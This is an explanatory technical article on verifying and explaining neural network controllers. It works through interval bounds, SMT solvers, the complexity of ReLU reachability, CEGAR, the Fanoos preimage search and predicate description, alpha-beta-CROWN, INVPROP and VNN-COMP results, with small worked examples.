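# Explaining and verifying neural network controllers with logical predicates over input regions

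## Learned controllers, predicates and sound abstraction

A neural network controller is a learned function that takes measurements of a system, such as the position and speed of a cart, and returns an action, such as a push to the left. Researchers who train controllers by trial and error usually call them policies. The system is the controller's environment, and the two form a closed loop because each action changes the next measurement. Training sets the numbers inside the network, so nobody has a list of the rules it follows. One way to recover something like that list is to find the input regions where the controller could behave in a given way and describe them in readable statements, such as "pole angle high". Closely related methods prove facts about the controller, for instance that it always brakes under certain conditions.

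A well-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype in which 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network receives five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

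### What the network computes

A feed-forward network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read. It has two inputs and three units, and its output is

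ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is the larger input, the first unit is on and adds x₁ − x₂, so the output is x₁. Otherwise, the first unit is off and the output is x₂. So the network computes the larger of its two inputs.

The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. For each fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, the network computes a single linear formula. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided pieces with a linear formula on each. This makes the network a piecewise linear function, but it can have a great many pieces.

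Testing covers only some of a network's possible inputs. Bollig gives a second network of the same shape with less tidy weights. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it also appears to compute the maximum, with small errors. But for (−5, −5), all three units output zero and the network returns its final constant, 0.07, although the maximum is −5. More tests would have caught this error, but testing every combination of a hundred values for each of five measurements takes ten billion runs and still leaves gaps between the grid points. The developers of ACAS Xu's predecessors ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

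### Describing sets of inputs

Reasoning about all the inputs in a region requires working with sets. Suppose a car sets its braking force with Bollig's maximum network, where x₁ is the radar's warning level and x₂ is the camera's, both between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | A true-or-false statement about inputs or outputs with an exact mathematical meaning | "Radar warning high" means x₁ ≥ 0.8 |
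| Box | A region with one interval per variable | x₁ from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.2 |
| Abstract state | A set of concrete states that the analysis handles as one | All readings with the radar warning high and the camera warning not high |
| Preimage | The inputs whose output lies in a chosen set | For "brakes at 0.8 or harder": x₁ ≥ 0.8 or x₂ ≥ 0.8 |
| Over-approximation | A set that contains every real case and perhaps some others | For that preimage: all readings with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8 |
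| Under-approximation | A set that contains only real cases and perhaps not all of them | For that preimage: only the readings with x₁ ≥ 0.8 |

The preimage in the table is L-shaped, so no single box matches it, but two predicates joined by "or" describe it exactly. Trained networks rarely have preimages this simple, so an approximation is usually necessary. The car certainly does not brake that hard at readings outside an over-approximation, and it certainly does at readings inside an under-approximation. Mixing the two up leads to confident but false statements. For example, the reading (0.5, 0.5) is inside the over-approximation, but the car brakes at only 0.5 there.

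A method is sound if its positive answers are always true of the model it analyses, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. In the car example, passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers is sound but not complete. The first unit lies between 0 and 1, and so does the sum of the other two terms, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle whether the braking force ever exceeds 1.2. It is loose because the calculation lets x₂ be 0 in one unit and 1 in another, although x₂ has the same value in both units for any actual reading.

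The remedy is refinement, or cutting the region into smaller boxes. With squares of side h, the largest upper bound on the force is 1 + h, so 25 squares of side 0.2 prove the claim. It is also true that the force never exceeds 1, but this method cannot prove it, because the bound stays above 1 however small the squares are.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides verification methods into approximate ones based on abstraction and complete ones based on constraints. Abstraction-based methods, like the interval calculation, in effect run the network on an infinite set of inputs at once. Constraint-based methods turn the question into a system of constraints and solve it.

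### Asking a solver, and why it is hard

The constraint-based approach commonly uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula with arithmetic true. To check a property, one writes the network, the input region and the negation of the property as a formula. For the car, the formula states that both warnings lie between 0 and 1, y is the network's output, and y > 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they give a concrete input that violates the property. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the property for every point of the region. In the car example none exist, so the solver proves that y ≤ 1 throughout the region, which the interval method could not do.

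Each ReLU enters the formula as two cases. If z is the weighted sum going into the unit and y is its output, then either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. If the case for every unit were fixed, checking whether any input in a given region leads to a given output region would be a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network.

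The problem is NP-hard, which is stronger evidence against a shortcut than the large number of cases alone. A fast method for all ReLU networks would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. Bollig's proof builds a network from a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which asks for truth values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause has a form like "A or B or C", where any of the letters may carry a "not".

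A fast method for deciding which outputs a ReLU network can reach would also solve 3SAT quickly, because a ReLU network can encode any 3SAT formula. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) evaluates a clause, since it equals 1 if at least one of the three truth values is 1 and equals 0 if all are 0. Requiring ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 to be zero forces a real-valued input r to be exactly 0 or 1, so it acts as a truth value. Under that requirement, the sum of the outputs for a formula's k clauses can reach k exactly when the formula has a solution.

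The problem is also no harder than NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows this by guessing "on" or "off" for every unit, after which only a linear program remains. (Katz and colleagues had guessed an input directly, without showing that one with reasonably few digits always exists.)

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a sharper result for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Verifying that the output never exceeds a threshold is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard for claims that no violation exists), whatever the threshold, and for any set of inputs that contains an open region.

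All this concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, lets a ReLU constraint be violated temporarily, tries to repair it, and splits into two cases only when repairs keep failing. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often resolved all the others. Reluplex solved eight simple test queries in at most 93 seconds each, while two general-purpose SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none of them within four hours. Proving a more demanding property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computation, and the solver timed out on four others. These results are not proofs in the strict sense, because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

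### Where the ideas come from

Predicate abstraction began with ordinary software, where an unbounded variable gives a program infinitely many states. In *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997), Graf and Saidi proposed choosing a few predicates and grouping all states on which those predicates have the same truth values. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ groups.

The tool works out which groups of states a program step can reach from a given group by asking a theorem prover, for each predicate, whether it must hold or must fail after the step. If the prover can show neither, the tool leaves the predicate undecided. This enlarges the set of possible next states but never drops a real one, so even a weak prover gives a sound over-approximation. For a simple protocol that resends lost messages, the tool needed 34 such proof attempts and 68 seconds, and produced five abstract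 states. These were too coarse to prove the protocol correct, and one of the two remedies that worked was to add another predicate. The user still had to choose the predicates.

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the repair in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their loop, known as CEGAR, builds an over-approximating model and checks the property on it. If the property holds there, it also holds of the real system, and the loop stops. If the check finds a violation, the program tries to replay it in the real system. If the replay succeeds, the violation is a genuine error. Otherwise it is a spurious counterexample, and the program splits the abstract state where the replay failed and starts again.

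Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the model can stay in "go" forever, which appears to refute the claim that the light always returns to red. The real light cannot do this, and splitting "go" removes the false counterexample. Finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, so they use a fast heuristic. With it, their method found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches after three refinements. Researchers have since adapted this refinement loop to neural policies.

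Neural network researchers wanted to extract readable rules from their networks. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, translated each unit into a rule about how many of its conditions must hold. They warned that extracted rules may omit things the network does or include things it doesn't. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried the network and fitted a decision tree to its answers. The measured agreement between the trees and their networks was close, but it did not rule out exceptions.

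Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, accepted a rule of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C" only after interval calculations and linear programming had excluded every exception. He tested this on a network that classified the joint positions of a table-mounted robot arm as safe or unsafe. One rule, with limits on only two of the five joints, covered 17.1% of all positions. About 11 rules covered half of the space, yet 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the border between safe and unsafe is curved and boxes fit it badly. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network, remarking that "neural networks are their own best description". Some 25 years later, Bayani and Mitsch (2020), in *Fanoos*, combined boxes, refinement and readable predicates in one interactive system.

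### Three different questions

The interval calculation and the solver address cases where we know the region but not what the controller does on it. For example, does the car always brake at 0.8 or harder when the radar warning is high?

To explain when a controller behaves in a given way, we start from the behaviour and look for the input region that produces it. The answer is the behaviour's preimage, or an approximation of it, and may consist of many separate pieces. A single violating input from a solver would be a poor answer because it identifies only one point in that region.

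Checking whether the closed loop is safe requires a model of the environment as well as the network. Whether the car stops before the obstacle depends on the tyres, the road and how early the warning rises, none of which appear in the network. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish in much the same way between checking one decision, enumerating regions and following the system over time. They note that a policy can be robust at every single step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound. Only three of the tools they tabulate cover more than one step. Analysing several steps is difficult partly because over-approximation accumulates, as each step starts from the already enlarged set produced by the previous one.

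## Finding the input regions that could produce a behaviour

Fanoos answers questions about when a controller behaves in a given way by searching for the inputs that could cause the behaviour. Bayani and Mitsch posted it in 2020 and published it in 2022, with tests on a controller for an inverted double pendulum (two linked poles balanced on a moving cart) and on a model of processor usage. For a small controller, the search can be done by hand. Later methods need fewer boxes of inputs, mainly because they calculate tighter bounds on the network's outputs in each box.

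### What a user can ask

A user of Fanoos builds questions out of named predicates, which come from a library written for the system under study. There are three forms of question:

| Form | The user describes | Fanoos looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When do you…?" | Outputs | Inputs that could produce them | When do you move at high speed? |
| "What do you do when…?" | Inputs | Outputs that could follow | What do you do when close to the target position and the target orientation? |
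| "What are the circumstances in which…?" | Inputs, outputs or both | Matching pairs of inputs and outputs | What are the circumstances in which you are close to the target position and steer right, or move at low speed? |

Answering a "when do you" question means finding a preimage. In all three forms, the condition can be in disjunctive normal form, meaning several "and" clauses joined by "or".

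Each form also has a "usually" variant, such as "when do you usually move at low speed?". For the plain questions, Fanoos checks whole boxes with a solver, so it needs the exact formula behind each predicate. For the "usually" variants, it only draws random points and keeps a region if at least one of them satisfies the condition, so the name is a little misleading.

The variant is meant to ignore cases that occupy no volume. Suppose a car must stay more than 10 cm from obstacles, and its controller guarantees a distance of at least 10 cm. The car can break the rule only at exactly 10 cm, a distance that random sampling will almost never hit. However, sampling can also miss a small region that matters. The rest of this section covers the plain questions, for which Fanoos considers every case.

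### How the search works

For a "when do you" question, the search goes as follows:

1. Cut the range of every input in half. With d inputs, this gives 2ᵈ starting boxes.
2. Push a box through the network with interval arithmetic, to get an output box that contains every output the network can return for it.
3. Discard the input box if nothing in its output box satisfies the question.
4. If the input box has reached a size limit, keep it. Otherwise split it and go back to step 2 with each piece.

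Step 2 works one unit at a time. A unit's weighted sum is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end. The sum is largest when these ends are swapped. ReLU and the other common activation functions never decrease as their input increases, so applying the function to these two sums gives the range of the unit's output.

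This range is exact for a single unit with independent inputs, but error arises between layers. Bayani and Mitsch give the example of a layer with two units whose outputs always lie on a diagonal line. The calculation passes the whole rectangle around that line to the next layer, although the network can never produce most of the points in that rectangle.

The solver in step 3 is given only the two boxes and the user's condition. Katz and colleagues gave their solver a much larger problem, with a pair of cases for every unit. If the solver in step 3 finds that every point of a box satisfies the condition, Fanoos splits the box down to the size limit without further checks.

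In step 4, Fanoos splits the side that is longest relative to the full range of its variable, because 20 millimetres and 20 radians can't be compared directly. It cuts that side in two with probability 0.8 and in three with probability 0.2, to balance speed against variety in the boxes. Two runs can therefore return different boxes for the same question, although Fanoos can store its splits and reuse them. The size limit is a fraction of each variable's range. The user picks its initial value, which is 0.125 in the published example session.

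Bayani and Mitsch call this search "CEGAR-like". Fanoos splits every undecided box, including those that contain real cases, until it reaches the limit. It then keeps the boxes that are still undecided, so the result over-approximates the preimage. The loop of Clarke and colleagues, by contrast, splits only after finding a spurious counterexample.

### A controller with two inputs

Consider a controller that reads a position x and a velocity v, both between −1 and 1, and returns

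u = ReLU(x + v) − ReLU(x − v).

When does u exceed 0.5? Halving both ranges gives four starting boxes.

| Box | ReLU(x + v) | ReLU(x − v) | Interval bound on u | True range of u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Keep |
| x ≤ 0, v ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Keep |
| x ≥ 0, v ≤ 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 1 | −2 to 0 | Keep, wrongly |
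| x ≤ 0, v ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | Discard |

The third box contains no input for which u exceeds 0.5, or even 0. The upper bound of 1 on u would require the first unit to output 1 while the second outputs 0. But the first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, v = 0, and the second outputs 0 only at x = 0, v = 0. As in the car example, interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same inputs.

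Splitting this box into four squares of side 0.5 fixes the error. The upper bounds on u are 0.5 in the two squares next to v = 0 and −0.5 in the two below them. None exceeds 0.5, so all four squares are discarded, leaving v ≥ 0. Cutting the box in half along x would have been enough, whereas cutting it along v leaves one half undecided. The choice of which side to cut can therefore significantly affect the amount of work.

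The answer "v ≥ 0" is a correct over-approximation, but it is loose. Checking the on and off cases of the two units shows that u exceeds 0.5 exactly when v > 0.25 and x + v > 0.5. This region covers 21% of the input space, while v ≥ 0 covers half.

Fanoos has no way to tell in advance which of the three kept boxes is the mistaken one, so with a smaller size limit it splits all of them. If every cut is a halving, the search ends with these boxes:

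| Size limit (fraction of range) | Boxes kept | Share of input space |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 75% |
| 1/4 | 5 | 31% |
| 1/8 | 18 | 28% |
| 1/16 | 63 | 25% |

The first refinement helps a great deal, but each later halving of the limit multiplies the number of boxes by about 3.5 and removes only a few per cent of the space. At a limit of 1/8, three of the 18 boxes still contain no input that produces the behaviour. They lie side by side between v = 0 and v = 0.25, where the true value of u never exceeds 0.5 but the interval bound is 0.75.

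### Tighter bounds on each box

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method for control problems. Suppose the sum z going into a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. Two straight lines then enclose the unit's output:

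αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

If a ReLU's input z cannot change sign on the box, the ReLU is always on or always off there and needs no approximation. The method works backward from the network's output, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. This takes about as long as one backward pass in ordinary training.

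In the box that interval arithmetic wrongly kept, x + v lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x + v) is at most (x + v + 1)/2. And x − v is never negative there, so the second unit is always on and outputs exactly x − v. Therefore

u ≤ (x + v + 1)/2 − (x − v) = 0.5 − 0.5x + 1.5v.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, v = 0, where it equals 0.5. This bound is above the true maximum of 0, but it is tight enough to rule out the box without splitting it.

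The slope α is free, and a good choice can save a lot of splitting. For example, the strip where x is between 0 and 1 and v is between 0 and 0.25 includes the three mistaken boxes from the table. In this strip, the first unit is always on, and the second may be on or off. With α = 0, the upper bound on u is x + v, which reaches 1.25. With α = 1, the bound is (x + v) − (x − v) = 2v, which never exceeds 0.5 and so rules out the whole strip in one step. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, which is what the "α" in its name refers to.

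When the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the box and bounds each piece again. This is branch and bound, and for a box of inputs it is much the same loop as in Fanoos. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose which side to cut. The first cuts the longest side. The second multiplies each side's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. They usually prefer the second, though it doesn't always help.

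A verifier can also split on a unit instead of an input, as Reluplex does. In the same box, if the first unit is on, then u = 2v, and if it is off, then u = v − x. Neither can be positive when v ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so the two cases give the exact maximum of 0. The "β" part of α,β-CROWN includes such on/off constraints in the bound calculation. Splitting on units is especially useful for images, where halving thousands of pixel ranges would be impractical.

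Results from an annual competition give a rough idea of how much each ingredient contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, and the queried property is true in 139 of them.

| Method | Tool | True properties proved, of 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, no splitting | SuperSimple | 54 |
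| Interval bounds with input splitting | Agate | 85 |
| Tighter bounds with splitting | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 139 each |

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tools ran on different hardware and Agate was an early version with a bug that spoiled its counterexamples. But Agate's method is close to the one in Fanoos, and with five inputs Agate left more than a third of the true properties unproved.

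The three best tools also found all 47 violations, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, whereas some of the original runs took days. (Vibecheck's developers built it with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, in two months.)

α,β-CROWN first looks for a violation by gradient descent, and can stop if it finds one. Fanoos searches for the whole preimage, so it has to continue until it has dealt with every part of the input space.

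### Working backwards from the output

The methods described so far use the user's condition only at the end, to decide whether to discard a box. INVPROP, the algorithm introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023), uses the condition earlier, to tighten the bounds inside the network. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

INVPROP computes a flat-sided region that contains the whole preimage. For a given direction, such as increasing v, it calculates a lower limit on how far in that direction an input must lie to produce the chosen output. The limits for several directions together form the region's boundary. Finding the best possible limit is NP-hard, so INVPROP replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds and relaxes the problem further into a formula for a looser limit, which can be tightened by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

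The two-input controller shows why the output condition is useful. Over the whole input space, s = x + v lies between −2 and 2, so the straight-line bound for the first unit is ReLU(s) ≤ (s + 2)/2. The second unit only subtracts from u, so u can exceed 0.5 only if ReLU(s) does. The bound then gives s > −1.

That smaller range for s gives a tighter line, ReLU(s) ≤ 2(s + 1)/3, which implies s > −0.25. Another round gives s > 0.3125. The first unit must then be on, so its output is exactly s and the condition becomes s > 0.5. With the first unit on, u is at most (x + v) − (x − v) = 2v, so v must exceed 0.25. These two limits, x + v > 0.5 and v > 0.25, describe the true region exactly. This took no box splitting, whereas the interval search kept 63 boxes and the region they covered was still too large.

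Results for larger networks are less neat, but repeated tightening is important there too. Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator, a simple object with a position and a velocity, controlled by a small network. They looked for the states from which the object would hit an obstacle up to ten steps later, so they inverted a function that chained together copies of the controller and the object's motion. INVPROP found a region with 1.46 times the true volume, while an earlier method, ReBreach-LP, found one with 4,021 times the true volume, even though it also split the input space. INVPROP took 18 seconds and ReBreach-LP took 43. The true volumes are estimates from a million random samples, but an error in them could hardly explain a gap this large.

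For a quadrotor drone with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds and ReBreach-LP, with 15,625 partitions, took 662 seconds. Kotha and colleagues say that INVPROP's region was 257 times smaller, but the volumes in their table, 0.0000249 and 0.064, differ by a factor of about 2,570.

The main weakness for explanation is that a region built this way is always convex, meaning that it has no dents, holes or separate parts. If a controller brakes hard in two unrelated situations, a single convex region has to cover everything between them. The remedy is again to split. Kotha and colleagues show this with a classifier that is supposed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They looked for the inputs that it treats as familiar, and these do not form a convex set. The results were:

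| Method | Volume relative to the true region | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation of each boundary, no splitting | 1.47 | 1,562 seconds |
| INVPROP, no splitting | 4.39 | 3.8 seconds |
| INVPROP on four pieces | 1.14 | 12 seconds |

Cutting the input space into four pieces gave a tighter result than solving for each boundary exactly, and took less than a hundredth of the time.

Fanoos uses boxes with interval bounds. Bayani and Mitsch chose boxes because they are easy to handle and to compare with predicates, but note that more precise shapes could be added.

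### How the cost grows

The number of inputs is the main obstacle. With a size limit of 1/8, the worst case is 64 boxes for two inputs, 32,768 for five, and more than a billion for ten. The search can check fewer because it discards many large boxes early, but tighter bounds only postpone the growth. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The worst case would then take about one batch for five inputs and tens of thousands of batches for ten.

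Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best in high dimensions when the enclosing region is a box, which needs only two boundaries per input, and to work poorly when the region is rounder. They also doubt that their way of splitting the input space will scale to many inputs. The time needed to tighten the bounds on every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, because each layer's bounds depend on all the others.

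*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic problem like 3SAT. Ordinary verification only has to decide whether a solution exists. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) adds that the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case, whether the method splits inputs or units. Existing methods also have no theoretical guarantee of how closely they will approximate the preimage, so they have to sample as they go to check their progress.

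For yes-or-no queries, current verifiers can handle quite large networks. The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in 2026. Some examples show what "large" means here:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Region each query covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
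|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (safety certificates for control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of each input | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |

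Difficulty depends more on how many inputs vary, and over how wide a range, than on the parameter count. A question like "when do you brake hard?" covers the controller's entire input space, so the closest comparison is cersyve, whose networks are tiny. Splitting was essential there, since Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple proved none of the six true properties with linear bounds alone.

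Finding the whole preimage takes longer than answering one query, even for small networks. Marzari and colleagues compare methods on VCAS, a set of networks for avoiding vertical collisions between aircraft. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP, which can compute under-approximations, covered 90.8% of the preimage in 12.8 seconds. On a harder task, in which one aircraft has to rejoin another in formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 78.7%.

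Exact methods have some problems that more computing time would not solve. Marzari and colleagues point out that on larger networks these methods often break the preimage into so many small pieces that they run out of memory, and that the pieces are hard to interpret even when they do fit.

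## Describing the regions in predicates

The search leaves Fanoos with a list of boxes, and the list can be very long. In Bayani and Mitsch's tests on the processor model, a single question could produce thousands of them. Fanoos turns the boxes into a readable answer with the help of its library of named predicates:

1. For each box, find the predicates that hold at every point in it.
2. Of these, keep the ones that fit the box most closely.
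3. Choose a small set of predicates that together describe all the boxes.
4. Drop any predicate that the rest of the set makes unnecessary.
5. Join the predicates that describe the same box with "and", and join the resulting conditions with "or".
6. List the conditions in order of how much of the boxes' volume they cover.

If no predicate fits a box well enough, Fanoos writes out the box's intervals instead.

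### Which predicates fit a box

The small controller with position x and velocity v again serves as an example. With a size limit of 1/4, the search for inputs where u exceeds 0.5 keeps five boxes. Suppose the library contains three predicates: "moving right" (v ≥ 0), "left of centre" (x ≤ 0) and "right of centre" (x ≥ 0).

Fanoos first evaluates each predicate at one random point in the box. If the predicate is false there, it can't hold on the whole box, so Fanoos rejects it. Fanoos sends only the remaining predicates to the solver, which searches for any point in the box where the predicate is false. Checking a random point first saves time without adding errors, because it can only rule predicates out.

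A predicate can pass this test and still be useless. For example, "on the track" (x between −1 and 1) is true of every box because it is true everywhere. So Fanoos also samples points outside the box, at growing distances, and notes which predicates fail first. It measures distance by the largest difference in any one variable, so the samples lie in a larger box around the original. A predicate whose boundary runs along the edge of the box fails just outside it, while a vaguer one still holds further out.

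| Box | x | v | Predicates true throughout | Distance at which each starts to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 1 | Left of centre, moving right | 0 and 0.5 |
| B | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | Right of centre, moving right | 0 and 0 |
| C | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Right of centre, moving right | 0.5 and 0 |
| D | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Right of centre, moving right | 0 and 0.5 |
| E | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Right of centre, moving right | 0.5 and 0.5 |

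The text of the 2022 paper and the pseudocode in the extended version differ on what happens next. According to the text, Fanoos keeps only the predicates that fail at the earliest distance, so box C keeps "moving right" and loses "right of centre". In the pseudocode, Fanoos continues sampling outward until the kept predicates put a condition on every variable, so box C keeps both. Bayani and Mitsch say that the pseudocode takes precedence. The final answer for these five boxes is the same in both versions, because Fanoos later considers every chosen predicate that is true of a box, not only those that fit it most closely.

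If the sampling reaches its outer limit before any predicate has failed, Fanoos treats the box as having no well-fitting predicate. This is how Fanoos excludes "on the track". Without this rule, one such box could add a very weak predicate to the description, and that predicate would also cover other boxes and hide the detail in them. Because the samples are random, Fanoos may occasionally misjudge how closely a predicate fits. But the solver has already checked that the predicate holds on the box, so a misjudgment only makes the description vaguer.

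### Choosing a small set

Choosing a few predicates that describe all the boxes is a version of the set cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, so Fanoos builds a cover greedily, adding the highest-scoring predicate in each round.

Most predicates mention only some of the variables. "Moving right" is true of all five boxes, for example, but leaves their positions open. The score therefore counts the boxes on which a predicate would add a condition on a variable that is still open:

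μ(p, C, R) = the number of boxes b such that (p, b) ∈ R and FV(p) ∩ UV(b, C) ≠ ∅.

Here p is the candidate predicate and C is the set of predicates chosen so far. R is the set of allowed pairs of predicates and boxes, which in this first covering are the close fits from the previous step. FV(p) is the set of variables that p mentions. UV(b, C) is the set of variables in box b that are not yet mentioned by any chosen predicate that is true of b.

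If every box keeps both of its predicates, as in the pseudocode, the scores are:

| Round | Moving right | Right of centre | Left of centre | Fanoos adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Moving right |
| 2 | Already chosen | 4 | 1 | Right of centre |
| 3 | Already chosen | Already chosen | 1 | Left of centre |

After the third round, no box has an open variable, so the covering is complete. A box adds one point to a predicate's score regardless of the box's size or how many open variables the predicate mentions. Fanoos breaks ties at random, so the wording of an answer can change between runs even if the boxes are the same.

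Bayani and Mitsch don't claim that the resulting set is close to the smallest possible. It can contain redundant predicates, because the first covering counts a predicate as covering a box only if it fits that box closely. Fanoos therefore runs the covering again, choosing only from the predicates already selected and counting each one for every box on which it is true.

The second covering can remove a predicate that the first one included. For example, the library could have a fourth predicate, "moving fast to the right" (v ≥ 0.5). It fits boxes A, D and E more closely than "moving right" does, so the first covering can include it. But boxes B and C are slower and still need "moving right". In the second covering, "moving right" scores five and "moving fast to the right" scores three, so Fanoos chooses "moving right" first. No box then has an open velocity, so the faster predicate scores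 zero and Fanoos drops it.

That makes the answer shorter, but it omits the fact that, left of centre, the controller's output exceeds 0.5 only if the velocity is above 0.5. A person describing the boxes would probably have said "moving fast to the right and left of centre, or moving right and right of centre", which covers 37.5% of the input space. Fanoos's answer covers 50%.

### Building the answer

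Fanoos now goes back to the boxes and collects, for each one, all the chosen predicates that are true of it. Each collection becomes a condition joined by "and", from which Fanoos leaves out any predicate that the others imply. Joining the conditions with "or" gives a formula in disjunctive normal form. For the five boxes, the formula is

(moving right and right of centre) or (moving right and left of centre).

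A person would shorten this to "moving right", since every position is either right or left of centre, but Fanoos has no step that rewrites two conditions as a simpler one. It can remove a whole condition if the others make it redundant, but neither of these is.

The 2022 paper describes one more filter at this point, which looks like a mistake. According to the formula in the text, Fanoos discards a box's collection of predicates if another box's collection contains all of them and more. Joining more predicates with "and" describes a smaller region, so the formula keeps the narrower condition and drops the wider one.

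The small controller shows the problem if the size limit is 1/2. The search then keeps three boxes, including the box with x ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 that it should have discarded. The only predicate true of that box is "right of centre". Another box has the larger collection "moving right, right of centre", so the filter would delete the separate condition "right of centre", and the answer would no longer describe the box with x ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0. This is harmless here because the controller never produces the behaviour in that box, but the filter could delete the description of a real case in the same way.

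According to the text, the filter only saves time, and the final redundancy check would give similar results without it. In this example, however, the check does the opposite of the filter. Bayani and Mitsch's pseudocode has no such filter, and its check removes a condition only if the remaining ones still cover its boxes. The check would therefore keep "right of centre", because no other condition covers the third box, and remove "moving right and right of centre", whose box is already covered. The answer becomes "right of centre, or moving right and left of centre", which describes all three boxes.

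The final redundancy check uses a solver to compare each condition with all the others together, so it can detect when two conditions jointly cover a box that neither covers alone. The two coverings can't detect this because they process one predicate and one box at a time.

### Ranking the conditions

Fanoos prints the conditions with two numbers each and sorts them by the first. Bayani and Mitsch describe the first number as the approximate share of the boxes' volume that only this condition covers, and the second as the share that it covers in total. In their example session, a user asks when the double pendulum controller usually gives a low torque together with a high estimate of how well things are going (its "state value"). The answer was:

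| Condition | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position near normal levels | 46% | 61% |
| Rate of change of second pole's angle near normal levels | 31% | 52% |
| Rate of change of first pole's angle high | 12% | 38% |
| Second pole's angle low | 6% | 22% |
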